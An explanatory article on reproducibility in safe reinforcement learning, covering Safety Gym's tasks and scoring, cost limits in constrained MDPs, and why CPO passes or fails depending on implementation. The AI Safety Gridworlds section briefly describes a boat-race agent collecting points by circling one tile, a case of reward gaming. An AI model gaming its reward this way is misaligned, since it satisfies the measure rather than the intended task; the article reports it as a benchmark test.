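# Reproducibility and benchmarks in safe reinforcement learning for robotic and multi-agent systems

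## What safe reinforcement learning measures and what it means to reproduce a result

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to earn higher scores. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the agent to keep harmful events below a limit that a designer sets. This requirement matters most when the agent controls a machine that shares space with people, such as a robot or a self-driving car.

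Researchers have proposed many algorithms for safe reinforcement learning, usually with results showing that the new one beats its predecessors. These results are hard to compare. In 2019, Ray, Achiam and Amodei complained in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that different papers used different environments and evaluation procedures. To address this, they introduced Safety Gym, the first common set of tasks and measures for the field.

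### A car, its goals and its hazards

One of the Safety Gym robots is a small simulated car with two independently driven wheels and a third that rolls freely behind. It moves on a flat floor among goals and hazards. The hazards are circles on the ground that the car can drive straight through. When the car reaches the goal, a new goal appears elsewhere and the hazards stay put. The episode ends after 1,000 time steps, and the next one starts with a reshuffled layout so that the car cannot succeed by memorising a route.

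The car's policy, the rule that picks its next action, is a neural network that turns sensor readings (the direction and distance of goals and hazards, the car's own motion) into commands for the wheels. After each step the simulator returns a reward, which is small for moving towards the goal and larger for reaching it. The sum of rewards over an episode, called the return, measures success at the task. Training runs the current policy for a batch of steps, works out which actions led to more reward than expected, adjusts the network to make those actions more likely, and repeats. Ray and colleagues trained the car for 10 million steps, or 10,000 episodes.

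A car that trains on reward alone will drive through hazards, because a straight line is the quickest way to the next goal. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark with a similar task, traces one episode for each of two trained policies. PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores safety, cut through the hazards and reached 33 goals. CRPO, which switches to reducing unsafe behaviour whenever there is too much of it, steered round most of the hazards and reached 31 goals, so it would rank below PPO if only goals were counted.

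The hazards therefore need a separate signal, the cost. In Safety Gym, the cost of a step is 1 if the car does something unsafe and 0 otherwise. Ray and colleagues object to the simpler approach of subtracting a penalty from the reward, because nobody can tell before training which penalty produces which level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the car keeps driving through hazards. If it is too large, the car may learn nothing, since it can avoid every penalty by standing still outside the hazards. A separate cost lets the designer state the requirement directly, as a cost limit, d, that the total cost must not exceed.

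The cost includes only the events that the designers chose to count. In the easier constrained version of the Goal task, for example, the car can hit a vase, which represents a fragile object, without adding to the cost. Critics therefore say that the approach moves the problem of specifying good behaviour instead of solving it. Ray and colleagues reply that people can also teach a cost function by example, and that a rule such as "do not strike a human" should transfer between tasks more easily than a reward does. They acknowledge that this reply is a conjecture.

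### The formula, and what "safe" means in it

The standard way to write the problem down is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities of passing from one state to another after each action, and a reward. The constrained version adds one or more costs, each with a limit. With a single cost it reads:

maximise over π: E[ Σₜ rₜ ]  subject to  E[ Σₜ cₜ ] ≤ d

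Here π is the policy, rₜ and cₜ are the reward and cost at step t, and the sums run over one episode. E is the expected value, the average over all episodes the policy could produce, given random layouts and any other randomness.

Ray and colleagues set d = 25. An episode has 1,000 steps and each unsafe step adds 1 to the cost, so the car may spend 25 steps, or 2.5% of its time, inside hazards and still count as safe. This limit applies to the average across episodes. One car might spend exactly 25 steps in hazards in every episode, while another spends none in nine episodes out of ten and 250 in the tenth. Both average 25, so the CMDP does not distinguish between them. Flageat, Lim and Cully (2023), in *Beyond Expected Return*, make the same point about reward, using a cooking robot as the example. A policy that makes a superb breakfast on 85% of mornings and burns the eggs on the rest can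 have the same expected return as one that makes a fair breakfast every day.

Other constraints would distinguish the two cars. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) lists a probabilistic constraint, which requires an episode's cost to stay within the limit with at least a given probability. With a limit of 25 and a probability of 95%, the steady car passes and the erratic one fails. Under a constraint on the worst tenth of episodes, the steady car's cost is 25 and the erratic car's is 250. Some definitions of safety are stricter, such as requiring that an agent never enter an unsafe state. But most papers limit expected total cost, so "safe" in their results tables means "within budget on average".

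The one exception is a cost limit of d = 0. Costs cannot be negative, so an average of zero rules out unsafe steps in every episode, apart from events of probability zero. *SB-TRPO* (2025), which aims at hard constraints, runs its comparisons at this limit. Gu and colleagues warn that a limit of zero can ruin the return.

### Reproduction and replication

Suppose a paper reports that algorithm A takes the car to more goals than algorithm B, and both stay within the limit of 25. Reproducing this result means getting it again with the paper's original code and settings. Replicating it means reaching the same conclusion with an independent experiment or an independent program written from the published description.

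Not everybody uses the words this way, though the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that awards badges to papers whose results others have checked, now does. ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* calls a result reproducible when an independent group obtains it using the authors' artifacts, such as their programs and data, and replicable when the group develops its own. Version 1.0 reversed the two terms, and ACM swapped them in 2020 on the advice of a standards organisation. Some of the old usage survives. *The State of Reproducibility Stamps for Visualization Research Papers* (2024) describes a "replicability stamp" in computer graphics, dating from 2016, which certifies what ACM would now call reproducibility. In official statistics, "results reproducibility" means finding the same thing in different data, according to *Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality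 Dimensions in Machine Learning in Official Statistics* (2024).

Reinforcement learning theory has a much stricter definition still. *Replicable Reinforcement Learning* (Eaton, Hussing and colleagues, 2023) defines an algorithm as replicable if two runs that share their internal random choices but gather fresh experience end, with high probability, in the identical policy. The paper's proofs assume a finite and fairly small number of states, which excludes a car with continuous sensor readings. For experiments like the car's, it seems enough for the conclusion to be the same.

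Reproducing or replicating a finding does not show whether it holds on other tasks. Algorithm A may beat algorithm B with the car but lose with a four-legged robot, or when the task is to push a box. *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (2024) uses the term "conceptual replicability" for testing the same hypothesis through a newly designed experiment. This is a similar idea, but it is simpler to ask whether a finding holds on other tasks.

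The meaning of a failed check depends on the kind of check. If the original code does not give the published result, that result came from chance or from something the paper did not disclose. A failed replication with newly written code is harder to interpret, because the new code may be wrong or the paper may have left out a step in the original code. Failure on another task does not overturn the original result, but it limits how widely the result applies. Running the same code again repeats its mistakes, as *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) notes, so a successful reproduction is rather weak evidence that the algorithm produced the result.

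### Where two experiments with the same algorithm can differ

PPO-Lagrangian adds a cost penalty to PPO and adjusts the penalty's weight during training. It is one of the most common baselines in the field, and readers might expect PPO-Lagrangian results from two papers to be comparable. The settings below come from Safety Gym, the command that SB-TRPO gives for large comparisons, and CRAX.

| | Ray and colleagues | *SB-TRPO* | Tomilin and colleagues |
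|---|---|---|---|
| Cost limit | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Training runs per task | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Steps per run | 10 million (car) | 20 million | 500 million |

These differences are at least visible. Others take some digging, and most of them fall under six heads.

- The version of the task. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, the successor to Safety Gym, kept the car but altered its physical parameters to stop it oscillating. Tomilin and colleagues made their own Goal task harder and warn that its scores are not comparable with published Safety-Gymnasium numbers.
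- The program. Published algorithms leave room for choices. The PPO of Ray and colleagues ends each update early to keep the policy from changing too much, where other programs typically use other devices.
- Hyperparameters, the settings that someone chooses before training. On a block-pushing task in CRAX, lowering a single setting that limits the size of PPO's updates took PPO-Lagrangian from behind a rival algorithm to ahead of it.
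- Seeds. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices of one training run, and several seeds mean several independent runs. With three of them, one freak run carries a third of the weight.
- The measure. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) observes that many benchmarks look only at the return and cost of the final policy, which leaves out whatever happened during training. The unit of cost varies as well. A step inside a round hazard costs 1 in Safety Gym, but in CRAX the charge grows with the depth of the intrusion, so a total of 25 no longer means 25 steps.
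- Averaging. Ray and colleagues divide each score by that of plain PPO on the same task and then average over tasks. Tomilin and colleagues count the tasks on which an algorithm stayed within the limit. An algorithm that respects the limit on seven tasks and breaks it wildly on the eighth looks good in the count and may look terrible in the average.

The formula for cost can also mislead, because Tomilin and colleagues define cost with discounting, which gives later steps less weight, but measure it without. With a common discount factor of 0.99, a car that never left a hazard would accumulate a discounted cost of at most 100, against 1,000 undiscounted. A limit of 25 is therefore much stricter when applied to the undiscounted cost.

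Authors can close many of these gaps by publishing more. *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (2026) lists what a complete release contains, including the random seeds, software versions, baseline configurations and the scripts that produce the tables. It also lists the episode length and the distribution of starting states among the details needed to check a result. Much the same mixture of custom programs and incompatible measures also exists in adversarial reinforcement learning, which studies agents under deliberate attack, as *RoAd-RL* (2026) reports.

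### Why a limit makes the problem worse

A paper on ordinary reinforcement learning reports one main number, the return, and if a second laboratory gets a return 4% lower, its result is 4% worse. A paper on safe reinforcement learning reports two, the return and the cost, which measures safety violations. Neither means much alone, because a car can achieve a perfect cost by standing still or an excellent return by ignoring hazards. A policy's return is therefore informative only together with its cost, and returns obtained under different cost limits are not comparable.

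Ray and colleagues rank every agent that exceeds the cost limit below every agent that stays within it, whatever their returns. A policy with an average cost of 24 and a poor return therefore ranks above one with a cost of 26 and an excellent return. The rationale is that a safety requirement usually has a point at which it is satisfied, and reducing cost further does not make the system safer in any useful sense. But a difference of two unsafe steps in a thousand, which would be negligible in a return, is enough to reverse the ranking here.

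Such close calls should be common, since an algorithm that maximises return under a cost limit has a reason to use up the whole allowance. In CRAX, the costs of three of the algorithms, including PPO-Lagrangian, stayed close to the limit under most of the settings tried. Measurement error does the most harm near the limit. The erratic car has 250 unsafe steps in one episode out of ten, so its true average cost is 25. If we average its cost over 128 test episodes, as Tomilin and colleagues do, the standard error is about 6.6. The measured average will then fall below 18 or above 32 roughly one time in three, and the car has a nearly even chance of passing. Ray and colleagues allow for this error when they average over many tasks, and accept a violation that is "within noise of zero". A table that marks each policy safe or unsafe doesn't include such a margin for error.

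An engineer who must vouch for a robot cannot try every algorithm on the machine, where each failed attempt may injure someone, and has to choose partly from published comparisons. If algorithm A beat algorithm B because of an unreported detail in A's code, an engineer who reimplements A may not get the benefit, and the robot may exceed its cost limit. The risk is greater with a group of robots. In Ji and colleagues' formulation, all the robots share one reward but each has its own costs and limits, so every added robot brings at least one more limit that it can narrowly exceed.

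## Safety Gym, the first common tasks and measures

Before Safety Gym, researchers tested safe reinforcement learning algorithms on tasks they built themselves or borrowed from others, often with changes. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced two tasks that others took up. In Point-Gather, a simulated point collects apples and must avoid bombs. In Point-Circle, it earns reward for running around a wide circle but must stay inside a strip narrower than the circle. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2019) used both tasks, and *IPO* (2019), which proposes a rival algorithm, has tasks with the same names.

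| Cost limit | Achiam and colleagues | Chow and colleagues | *IPO* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Circle | 5 | 7 | 0.2 |
| Point-Gather | 0.1 | 2 or 4 | 0.005 |

The limits in *IPO* apply to a mean, so they are on a different scale. The limits in the other two columns apply to the same quantity but still differ. In Point-Gather, Achiam and colleagues allowed the agent about one bomb every ten episodes, while Chow and colleagues allowed two or four per episode, depending on the algorithm. Chow and colleagues also took 10 points off the reward for each bomb, which gave their agent a reason to avoid bombs even without a constraint. Because of these differences, nobody could tell from the two sets of results which algorithm was better at Point-Gather.

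The measures of safety during training differed too. Both groups plotted cost against training time and preferred the algorithm whose curve had fewer or smaller spikes above the limit. Chow and colleagues report that the cost of a Lagrangian method "tends to jiggle around" the limit. Other researchers counted how many times the agent entered a bad state during training. Ray and colleagues preferred the count, although one of them, Achiam, had also worked on a paper that used the curves. They said the count should cover everything the agent did while learning, not just separate test episodes.

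### Why AI Safety Gridworlds did not fill the gap

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) had already introduced a public set of safety tasks, in which an agent moves one cell at a time on a grid of at most 10 by 10 cells. The tasks cover eight safety problems, most of which have little to do with accidents during learning. In the boat race, for example, the agent gets 3 points whenever it sails onto an arrow tile in the right direction, so it can collect points by going back and forth over one tile instead of racing. Leike and colleagues score the agent with a performance function that it never sees, which here measures its progress round the track. The task tests what an agent does when its reward is badly designed.

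Only one of the worlds deals with safe exploration, which means avoiding harm while learning. A robot that is not waterproof has to cross an island, and at every step it receives its distance from the water. Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow. Both learned to reach the goal, but only after stepping into the water more than 100 times, because neither had a mechanism for using the distance to stay out of the water.

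A gridworld task like this cannot rank algorithms for robots, because its agent has four actions and no momentum, whereas a robot's motors take continuous commands and its body keeps moving after they stop. Leike and colleagues named "3D worlds with physics" as a next step. They also trained each agent 20 times per world and discarded the worst quarter of the runs to reduce the variance. That seems acceptable for illustrating a problem, but it would not suit a safety benchmark, because anyone judging whether an algorithm is safe will particularly want to know about the worst runs.

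### Three robots, three tasks, three levels

Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym on MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and gave it three robots. Point moves in a plane, with one actuator for turning and another for driving. Car, the vehicle described earlier, has to coordinate its two driven wheels even to go straight. Doggo has four legs with three controls each, so it must first learn to walk.

Each robot can attempt three tasks. In Goal, it travels to a series of target areas. In Button, it presses whichever button is lit, and in Push, it moves a box to a target. Every combination of robot and task comes in three levels. Level 0 contains nothing unsafe, so researchers can use it to check that an algorithm can learn the task at all. Level 1 has some unsafe elements and level 2 has many. This makes 27 environments, 18 of which have a constraint.

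Besides the hazards, the unsafe elements include vases that the robot can knock aside, rigid pillars, and "gremlins", which are moving objects that the robot must avoid. In the Button task, the unlit buttons also count as unsafe. The simulator reports a separate cost for each kind of element, but Ray and colleagues merged them into a single 0 or 1 in their experiments, so a robot that hits a gremlin while standing in a hazard incurs the same cost as one that grazes the hazard's edge. One limit then covers everything, but the results do not show which accidents happened.

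Ray and colleagues reshuffle the layout every episode in all 27 environments because an agent can succeed in older benchmarks, such as the Atari video games, with little or no ability to generalise. They did not set aside separate layouts for testing, though their tools allow it, so a good score means that the robot copes with new arrangements of familiar objects. Perception is easier than on a real robot. The simulator calculates the distance readings from its own list of objects and gives each kind of object its own channel, so the robot does not have to distinguish between kinds of object, such as vases and pillars.

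### The scoring rules

Ray and colleagues measure three things: the average return per episode, Jᵣ; the average cost per episode, J꜀; and the cost rate, ρ꜀, which is the total cost incurred during training divided by the number of training steps. They compare the first two at the end of training. They include the cost rate because a policy can be safe by the end of training even if many accidents happened along the way. Accidents in a simulator hurt nobody, but Ray and colleagues expected some training to move to the real world, since simulators reproduce human behaviour poorly.

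The cost rate has a simple relation to the limit. If an episode lasts T steps, then the average training episode stayed within the limit when

ρ꜀ × T ≤ d

For example, a car with T = 1,000 and d = 25 might average 60 unsafe steps per episode over its first 2,000 episodes and 20 over the remaining 8,000. Its final policy is within the limit. However, its total cost over 10 million training steps is 120,000 + 160,000 = 280,000, which is a cost rate of 0.028. That is an average of 28 per 1,000-step episode, which is above the limit.

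If the same car trains for another 10,000 episodes at 20 unsafe steps each, its cost rate falls to 0.024 and the run passes, although the bad early episodes are unchanged. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that a much longer run can "average away" early harm. They also point out that a car whose cost swings between 0 and 50 during training can have the same cost rate, 0.025, as a car that stays at 25 throughout, even though the swinging one is clearly worse. They kept the measure because it corresponds directly to the number of unsafe events. Counting only the cost above the limit would ignore the first 25 unsafe steps of every episode, which also carry risk.

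The ranking has two stages. Any agent over the limit ranks below any agent within it, as described earlier. Between two agents within the limit that trained for the same number of steps, agent A₁ dominates agent A₂ if

Jᵣ(A₁) ≥ Jᵣ(A₂) and ρ꜀(A₁) ≤ ρ꜀(A₂), with at least one of the two strict.

Once both agents have passed, the final cost does not affect the comparison. If one agent has the higher return and the other has the lower cost rate, neither dominates, so the rule does not rank them.

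Before averaging over tasks, Ray and colleagues normalise each score against plain PPO's as follows:

- normalised return = Jᵣ / Jᵣ(PPO)
- normalised violation = max(0, J꜀ − d) / max(10⁻⁶, J꜀(PPO) − d)
- normalised cost rate = ρ꜀ / ρ꜀(PPO)

Suppose PPO has a return of 20 and a cost of 125 on some task, and another algorithm has a return of 10 and a cost of 35. With d = 25, the second algorithm has a normalised return of 0.5 and a normalised violation of 10/100 = 0.1. The max(0, …) in the numerator means that extra caution on one task cannot cancel a violation on another. The 10⁻⁶ in the denominator prevents division by zero, but if PPO had stayed within the limit on a task, even a slight violation by another algorithm would have produced an enormous normalised violation. This did not happen, because PPO's average violation in the results is exactly 1, which implies that it broke the limit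 on every task.

Three runs of one algorithm on all 18 tasks take about 2.2 billion steps, because each run lasts 10 million steps with Point or Car and 100 million with Doggo. When compute is limited, Ray and colleagues recommend six tasks: Point on Goal at levels 1 and 2, Point on Button and Push at level 1, and Car and Doggo on Goal at level 1. Three runs on each of these take 450 million steps, about a fifth as many.

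### What the first results showed

Ray and colleagues tested PPO and TRPO, an older algorithm that restricts how far each update can move the policy. They ran each with and without a Lagrangian penalty for cost. They also tested CPO, the algorithm from *Constrained Policy Optimization*, which did surprisingly badly. The scores below are averages over the 18 tasks, with three seeds per task and a cost limit of 25.

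| Normalised score | PPO | TRPO | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return | 1.0 | 1.094 | 0.24 | 0.331 |
| Violation | 1.0 | 1.132 | 0.026 | 0.018 |
| Cost rate | 1.0 | 1.004 | 0.245 | 0.265 |

The Lagrangian versions nearly eliminated the violations. On a task where PPO exceeds the limit by 100 unsafe steps per episode, a violation of 0.026 means exceeding it by fewer than three. But the Lagrangian versions lost between two thirds and three quarters of PPO's return, so the tasks do involve a trade-off between success and safety, which a benchmark of this kind needs.

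Results differed greatly between robots, which the averages do not show. PPO-Lagrangian kept 35% of PPO's return with Point and 37% with Car, but none with Doggo, where TRPO-Lagrangian kept 5%. Plain PPO had learned to walk Doggo to its goals, and the Lagrangian methods could stay within a limit with the simpler robots, so the difficulty seems to be learning to do both at once. PPO-Lagrangian's violation with Doggo was 0.021, which would look like a success to anyone who ignored the return.

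The ranking of the algorithms also depends on the choice of tasks. Across all 18, TRPO-Lagrangian has the higher return and PPO-Lagrangian the lower cost rate, so neither dominates. On the recommended six, TRPO-Lagrangian dominates, with a return of 0.565 against 0.38 and a cost rate of 0.322 against 0.323. However, a gap of 0.001 in cost rate, from three seeds per task, is weak evidence that it is better on both measures. The six tasks are also easier on average, because only one is at level 2 and only one uses Doggo, whereas in the full set half are at level 2 and a third use Doggo. Normalised returns from the two sets are therefore not comparable. Ray and colleagues also tuned the settings by hand, and warn against reading the scores as the best that each type of algorithm can do.

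### The case for constraints

Safety Gym separates reward from cost on the grounds that a designer should not have to guess the right penalty in advance. In earlier work, Achiam and colleagues trained a four-legged robot called Ant on the Circle task with a fixed penalty for unsafe behaviour. With a penalty weight of 1, Ant pursued the reward and incurred very high costs, while with a weight of 5 it kept costs down but never learned to earn any reward. A usable weight may well exist in between, but finding it would take more training runs, some of which would do damage on a physical robot.

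OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the benchmark's announcement post, explains constraints with the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine is fixed and trips pay well enough, the car may do best by driving recklessly. With a constraint, the designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and the fine goes up during training until the car meets it. The designer still has to choose a number, but a collision rate is much easier to debate and compare with accident records than a fine measured in units of reward.

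Ray and colleagues also point out that fixed penalties do not require safe behaviour during training, even when the final policy is safe. Stating the requirement as a constraint does not enforce it either, since Chow and colleagues observe that Lagrangian methods often break the limit during training.

Ray and colleagues also reject some definitions of safety that need no constraint. One calls an agent safe if it can always get back to an earlier state, but this forbids useful irreversible actions, such as welding two parts together, along with harmful ones. Other definitions depend only on the return, for example by requiring that it vary little. They object that these confuse doing the task badly with causing harm.

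None of this helps if the cost function is wrong, as the critics discussed earlier object. Ray and colleagues also reply that separating the "do"s from the "don't"s should make learning easier, because algorithms that exploit a problem's structure generally need less data. Their conjecture that the "don't"s also transfer better between tasks is plausible for a rule about hitting people. It is less plausible for Safety Gym's own Button task, where the forbidden buttons are the ones that are not lit, and change whenever the goal does. The first experiments did not test the reply, since the constrained algorithms trained on the same cost that Ray and colleagues used to score them. Researchers still use the gridworlds to study the critics' objection directly, because their performance functions are hidden from the agent. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026)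 describes experiments on five of them, in which the agent never receives the safety objective and has to work out from experience what is dangerous. Ray and colleagues list combining constraints with learned specifications as future work, and suggest studying it on Safety Gym's tasks.

### What each user still had to choose

Safety Gym gave researchers common tasks and a common cost signal, and OpenAI released algorithm code with it that let them rerun the first experiments. Later work built on Safety Gym, including the benchmark *GUARD* (2023), but Safety Gym's software became outdated and eventually needed a successor. The cost rate was less widely adopted because, as *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* observes, many benchmarks score only the final policy.

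Ray and colleagues deliberately left the constraint function and its limit unspecified in the environments. The environments report a cost at each step, and the constraint function turns those costs into a requirement on, say, the average episode or the worst ones. Ray and colleagues regard the constraint function as part of the algorithm and the limit as a decision for the human designer. They do not explain why they used a limit of 25 in their own experiments.

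This freedom is reasonable because the acceptable number of accidents depends on what the robot is for, but it means that two papers can use the same Safety Gym task with different limits and so solve different problems. OpenAI hoped at the release that governments might one day use such measures in safety standards, but a standard would have to fix the limit that the benchmark leaves open. Researchers continued to set limits paper by paper. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020), which appeared about three months after Safety Gym, uses a limit of 50 on the older Circle tasks, where Achiam and colleagues had used 5 or 10. It also tests an Ant with a speed limit and sets the cost limit at 103.12.

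## One algorithm, three programs, different verdicts

Even when researchers agree on tasks and scores, their results for an algorithm can depend on which program they use to run it. Achiam and colleagues introduced Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) in 2017 and found that it kept costs close to the limit throughout training. In later tests, it far exceeded the limit in one benchmark and mostly stayed within it in another. When a third group ran three programs for CPO on the same walking task, two stayed within the limit and one exceeded it by 85%.

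### How CPO updates a policy

A Lagrangian method can guarantee a safe policy only once training has settled, whereas CPO aims to satisfy the cost limit after every update. It picks the policy with the highest expected reward among those that are close to the current policy and have an expected cost within the limit. *CSPO* (2026), which proposes a newer algorithm, writes the changes in reward and cost as averages over the states that the new policy would visit. The new policy has not run yet, so Achiam and colleagues average over the states that the current policy visited instead. This is accurate only if the two policies are similar, so CPO restricts how far each update can move the policy.

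The program first runs the current policy for a batch of episodes and estimates four quantities:

- g, the gradient of the reward, which gives the effect of each network parameter on expected reward
- b, the gradient of the cost, which gives the effect of each parameter on expected cost
- c, the current expected cost minus the limit d, which is positive if the policy is over the limit
- H, a matrix that measures how much a change in the parameters alters the policy's choice of actions

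It then solves for x, the change to make in the parameters:

maximise gᵀx  subject to  c + bᵀx ≤ 0  and  ½ xᵀHx ≤ δ

In this model, reward and cost change linearly with the parameters, while the measure of policy change is quadratic. The implementer sets δ, the largest permissible change. The solution has the form

x = H⁻¹(g − νb) / λ

where ν is the weight on cost and λ scales the step to fit within δ. A Lagrangian method carries its weight over from one update to the next and adjusts it gradually. CPO calculates ν afresh each time.

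Suppose a policy has two parameters, H is the identity matrix and δ is 0.005, so the step x can be at most 0.1 long. Raising the first parameter by 0.01 adds 1 to the expected cost, and the second parameter has no effect on cost. If the limit is 25 and the current cost is 30, the step must lower the first parameter by at least 0.05, and CPO can use the rest of the permitted length to gain reward. If the current cost is 40, no permitted step reaches the limit, because the largest possible reduction is 10. CPO then takes a recovery step. It ignores reward and moves as far as δ permits in the direction that lowers cost fastest, which should bring the cost to 30.

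The linear model may be wrong over the full length of a step, so the program ends with a line search. It estimates the proposed policy's cost and its distance from the current policy, then shortens the step until both are acceptable. These estimates use the batch the program already has, so the search can accept an unsafe policy if that batch happens to understate the cost.

An implementer has to choose the batch size and how to estimate advantages, from which the program calculates g and b. The advantage of an action is the extra reward or cost it leads to, compared with the policy's average from the same state, and it can't be observed directly. Inverting H takes too long for a network with thousands of parameters, so programs approximate H⁻¹g and H⁻¹b with an iterative technique, the conjugate gradient method, and the implementer decides when to stop iterating. The implementer also decides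 how quickly to shorten the step in the line search and when to abandon the search.

Because c is a cost per episode, bᵀx must be in the same units. The original formula therefore multiplies the average cost advantage by 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. Achiam and colleagues used a γ of 0.995, which makes the multiplier 200. A program without it would underestimate the effect of every step on cost by a factor of 200, and the line search would not detect the error because it relies on the same estimate.

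Achiam and colleagues also prove a bound on how far an update can overshoot the limit:

overshoot ≤ √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy in any state. With the CPO paper's settings (δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.995), the bound is about 5,600 times ε. An ε of 0.01 would therefore permit an overshoot of 56, while the limits in the paper's experiments were 10 or less. The bound also assumes that the program solves the update exactly. Whether CPO stays within its limit therefore has to be tested experimentally.

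### The original experiments and their safety margin

Because of these approximations, Achiam and colleagues added a safety margin, which they call cost shaping. A second neural network predicts the probability that the agent will enter an unsafe state within the next few steps (5 for the point robot, 20 for the others), and the program adds this probability to the cost. In the Circle task, an agent about to leave the safe strip therefore incurs some cost before it crosses the line. The shaped cost is never lower than the true cost, so keeping it within the limit is a stricter requirement.

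With this margin, CPO kept costs close to the limit for a point, a four-legged ant and a simple humanoid. A Lagrangian method with the same kind of restricted update often went above or below the limit during training. But the main results plot the shaped cost, except in Point-Gather, where Achiam and colleagues used no shaping because the episodes are only 15 steps long. They measured the true cost in a separate comparison of CPO with and without shaping. Shaping removed almost all of the overshoot. CPO without shaping, the version that later researchers adopted, was only "nearly constraint-satisfying" even on these original tasks.

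### Far over the limit in Safety Gym

Ray and colleagues left out cost shaping when they tested CPO on Safety Gym. Averaged over the 18 tasks, CPO's normalised return was 0.784, more than twice that of either Lagrangian method. But its normalised violation was 0.593, which means its excess over the cost limit was on average 59% of PPO's. The violation was about 0.36 with the Point and Car robots but 1.065 with Doggo, where CPO exceeded the limit by slightly more than PPO, which ignores cost.

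Ray and colleagues point out that this contradicts the 2017 result. They blame approximation errors in CPO and infer that their tasks are harder than the earlier ones. Achiam worked on both papers, so unfamiliarity with the algorithm or a wish to see it lose probably doesn't explain the difference.

Approximation errors cannot fully explain CPO's results, though, because TRPO-Lagrangian restricts its updates with much the same approximations and barely exceeded the limit. The difference may lie in how the two methods set the weight on cost. A Lagrangian method keeps raising that weight while the policy is over the limit, even if its estimates of how each step affects cost are consistently wrong. CPO starts afresh at each update, so it can repeat the same error. This is a conjecture that Ray and colleagues did not test. They also did not run CPO with cost shaping, which would have shown how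 much the missing margin mattered.

### Mostly within the limit in Bullet-Safety-Gym

Gronauer (2022), in *Bullet-Safety-Gym*, also tested CPO without cost shaping but reached a more favourable verdict. The benchmark runs on PyBullet, a free physics engine, and combines four agents (a ball, a car, a drone and a four-legged ant) with four tasks. Circle and Gather come from the original CPO experiments, and Reach resembles Safety Gym's Goal. Run rewards the agent for moving fast down an avenue, with a cost for leaving it or going too fast. CPO finished over the cost limit on only three of the 16 combinations: by 21% with the drone on Reach, by 5% with the ball on Run, and by 2% with the car on Run.

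This safety came with a lower return. Averaged over the 16 tasks, CPO earned 35% of plain TRPO's return, while TRPO-Lagrangian earned 48% but exceeded the limit on three tasks. In Safety Gym, by contrast, CPO had a high return and a large violation.

Gronauer's method of choosing scores favours a pass. For each task, he trained CPO with nine combinations of settings, four runs each, and reported the combination with the best return among those that met the limit. A pass therefore means that at least one of the nine combinations met the limit on average. He also switched off the random noise in the policy's actions for the final test, which can change the measured cost. CPO's cost was within 5% of the limit on seven of the 13 tasks it passed and two of the three it failed. Because these margins are small and each score comes from only four runs, a repeat of the experiment could easily give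 a different number of failures.

Gronauer credits another change, which was to reduce exploration noise steadily towards zero during training. A policy adds this random noise to its actions so that it tries different ones. He writes that CPO overshot the limit in Safety Gym with constant noise, and that it could meet the limit with the reduction. This is plausible, because a robot following a narrow safe path will stray from it if its actions are noisy. However, he did not compare CPO with and without the reduction. His tasks, simulator and tuning also differed from Safety Gym's, and any of these could account for the better result.

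### Three programs on the same tasks

Ji and colleagues removed some of these differences when they checked SafePO, their library of algorithms. They ran CPO from SafePO and from two older programs on the same ten tasks, with a cost limit of 25. The older programs were Safety Starter Agents, which OpenAI had released with Safety Gym, and RL-Safety-Algorithms, which Gronauer had written for the Bullet-Safety-Gym experiments. In each cell of the table, the first number is reward as a fraction of plain PPO's, and the second is cost as a multiple of the limit, so a cost above 1 is a violation.

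| Task | SafePO | Safety Starter Agents | RL-Safety-Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, Goal level 1 | 0.78, 1.63 | 0.94, 2.49 | 0.46, 1.25 |
| Point, Button level 1 | 0.12, 1.61 | 0.70, 3.01 | 0.03, 3.25 |
| Humanoid, velocity | 0.71, 0.01 | 0.05, 0.19 | 0.36, 0.83 |
| Walker2d, velocity | 0.39, 0.81 | 0.44, 1.85 | 0.05, 0.67 |

Walker2d is a simulated two-legged robot. In the velocity task, it is rewarded for moving faster but must stay within a speed limit. With SafePO, CPO earned 39% of PPO's reward at a cost of about 20 per episode, within the limit of 25. With Safety Starter Agents, it earned 44% of PPO's reward, but its cost was about 46, over the limit. With RL-Safety-Algorithms, its cost was about 17, but it earned only 5% of PPO's reward. Depending on the program, a researcher would have concluded that CPO is safe and reasonably capable, that it is unsafe, or that it is safe but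 nearly useless.

CPO exceeded the limit with every program on the four of the ten tasks that involve navigating to goals or buttons, as in Safety Gym. That includes Gronauer's program, with which CPO had met the limit on most of the Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks. If each program had suitable settings, this supports Ray and colleagues' inference that Safety Gym's tasks are unusually hard for CPO.

CPO stayed within the limit on all six velocity tasks with SafePO, on five with RL-Safety-Algorithms and on three with Safety Starter Agents. Whether it met the limit depended on the program for four of the six robots, including Walker2d. Some of these differences are small. For the Swimmer robot, the three costs were 0.82, 1.11 and 0.82, and chance could produce such a gap when each score comes from a handful of training runs. Chance is a less plausible explanation for Walker2d, where one program's cost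 was more than twice that of either of the others.

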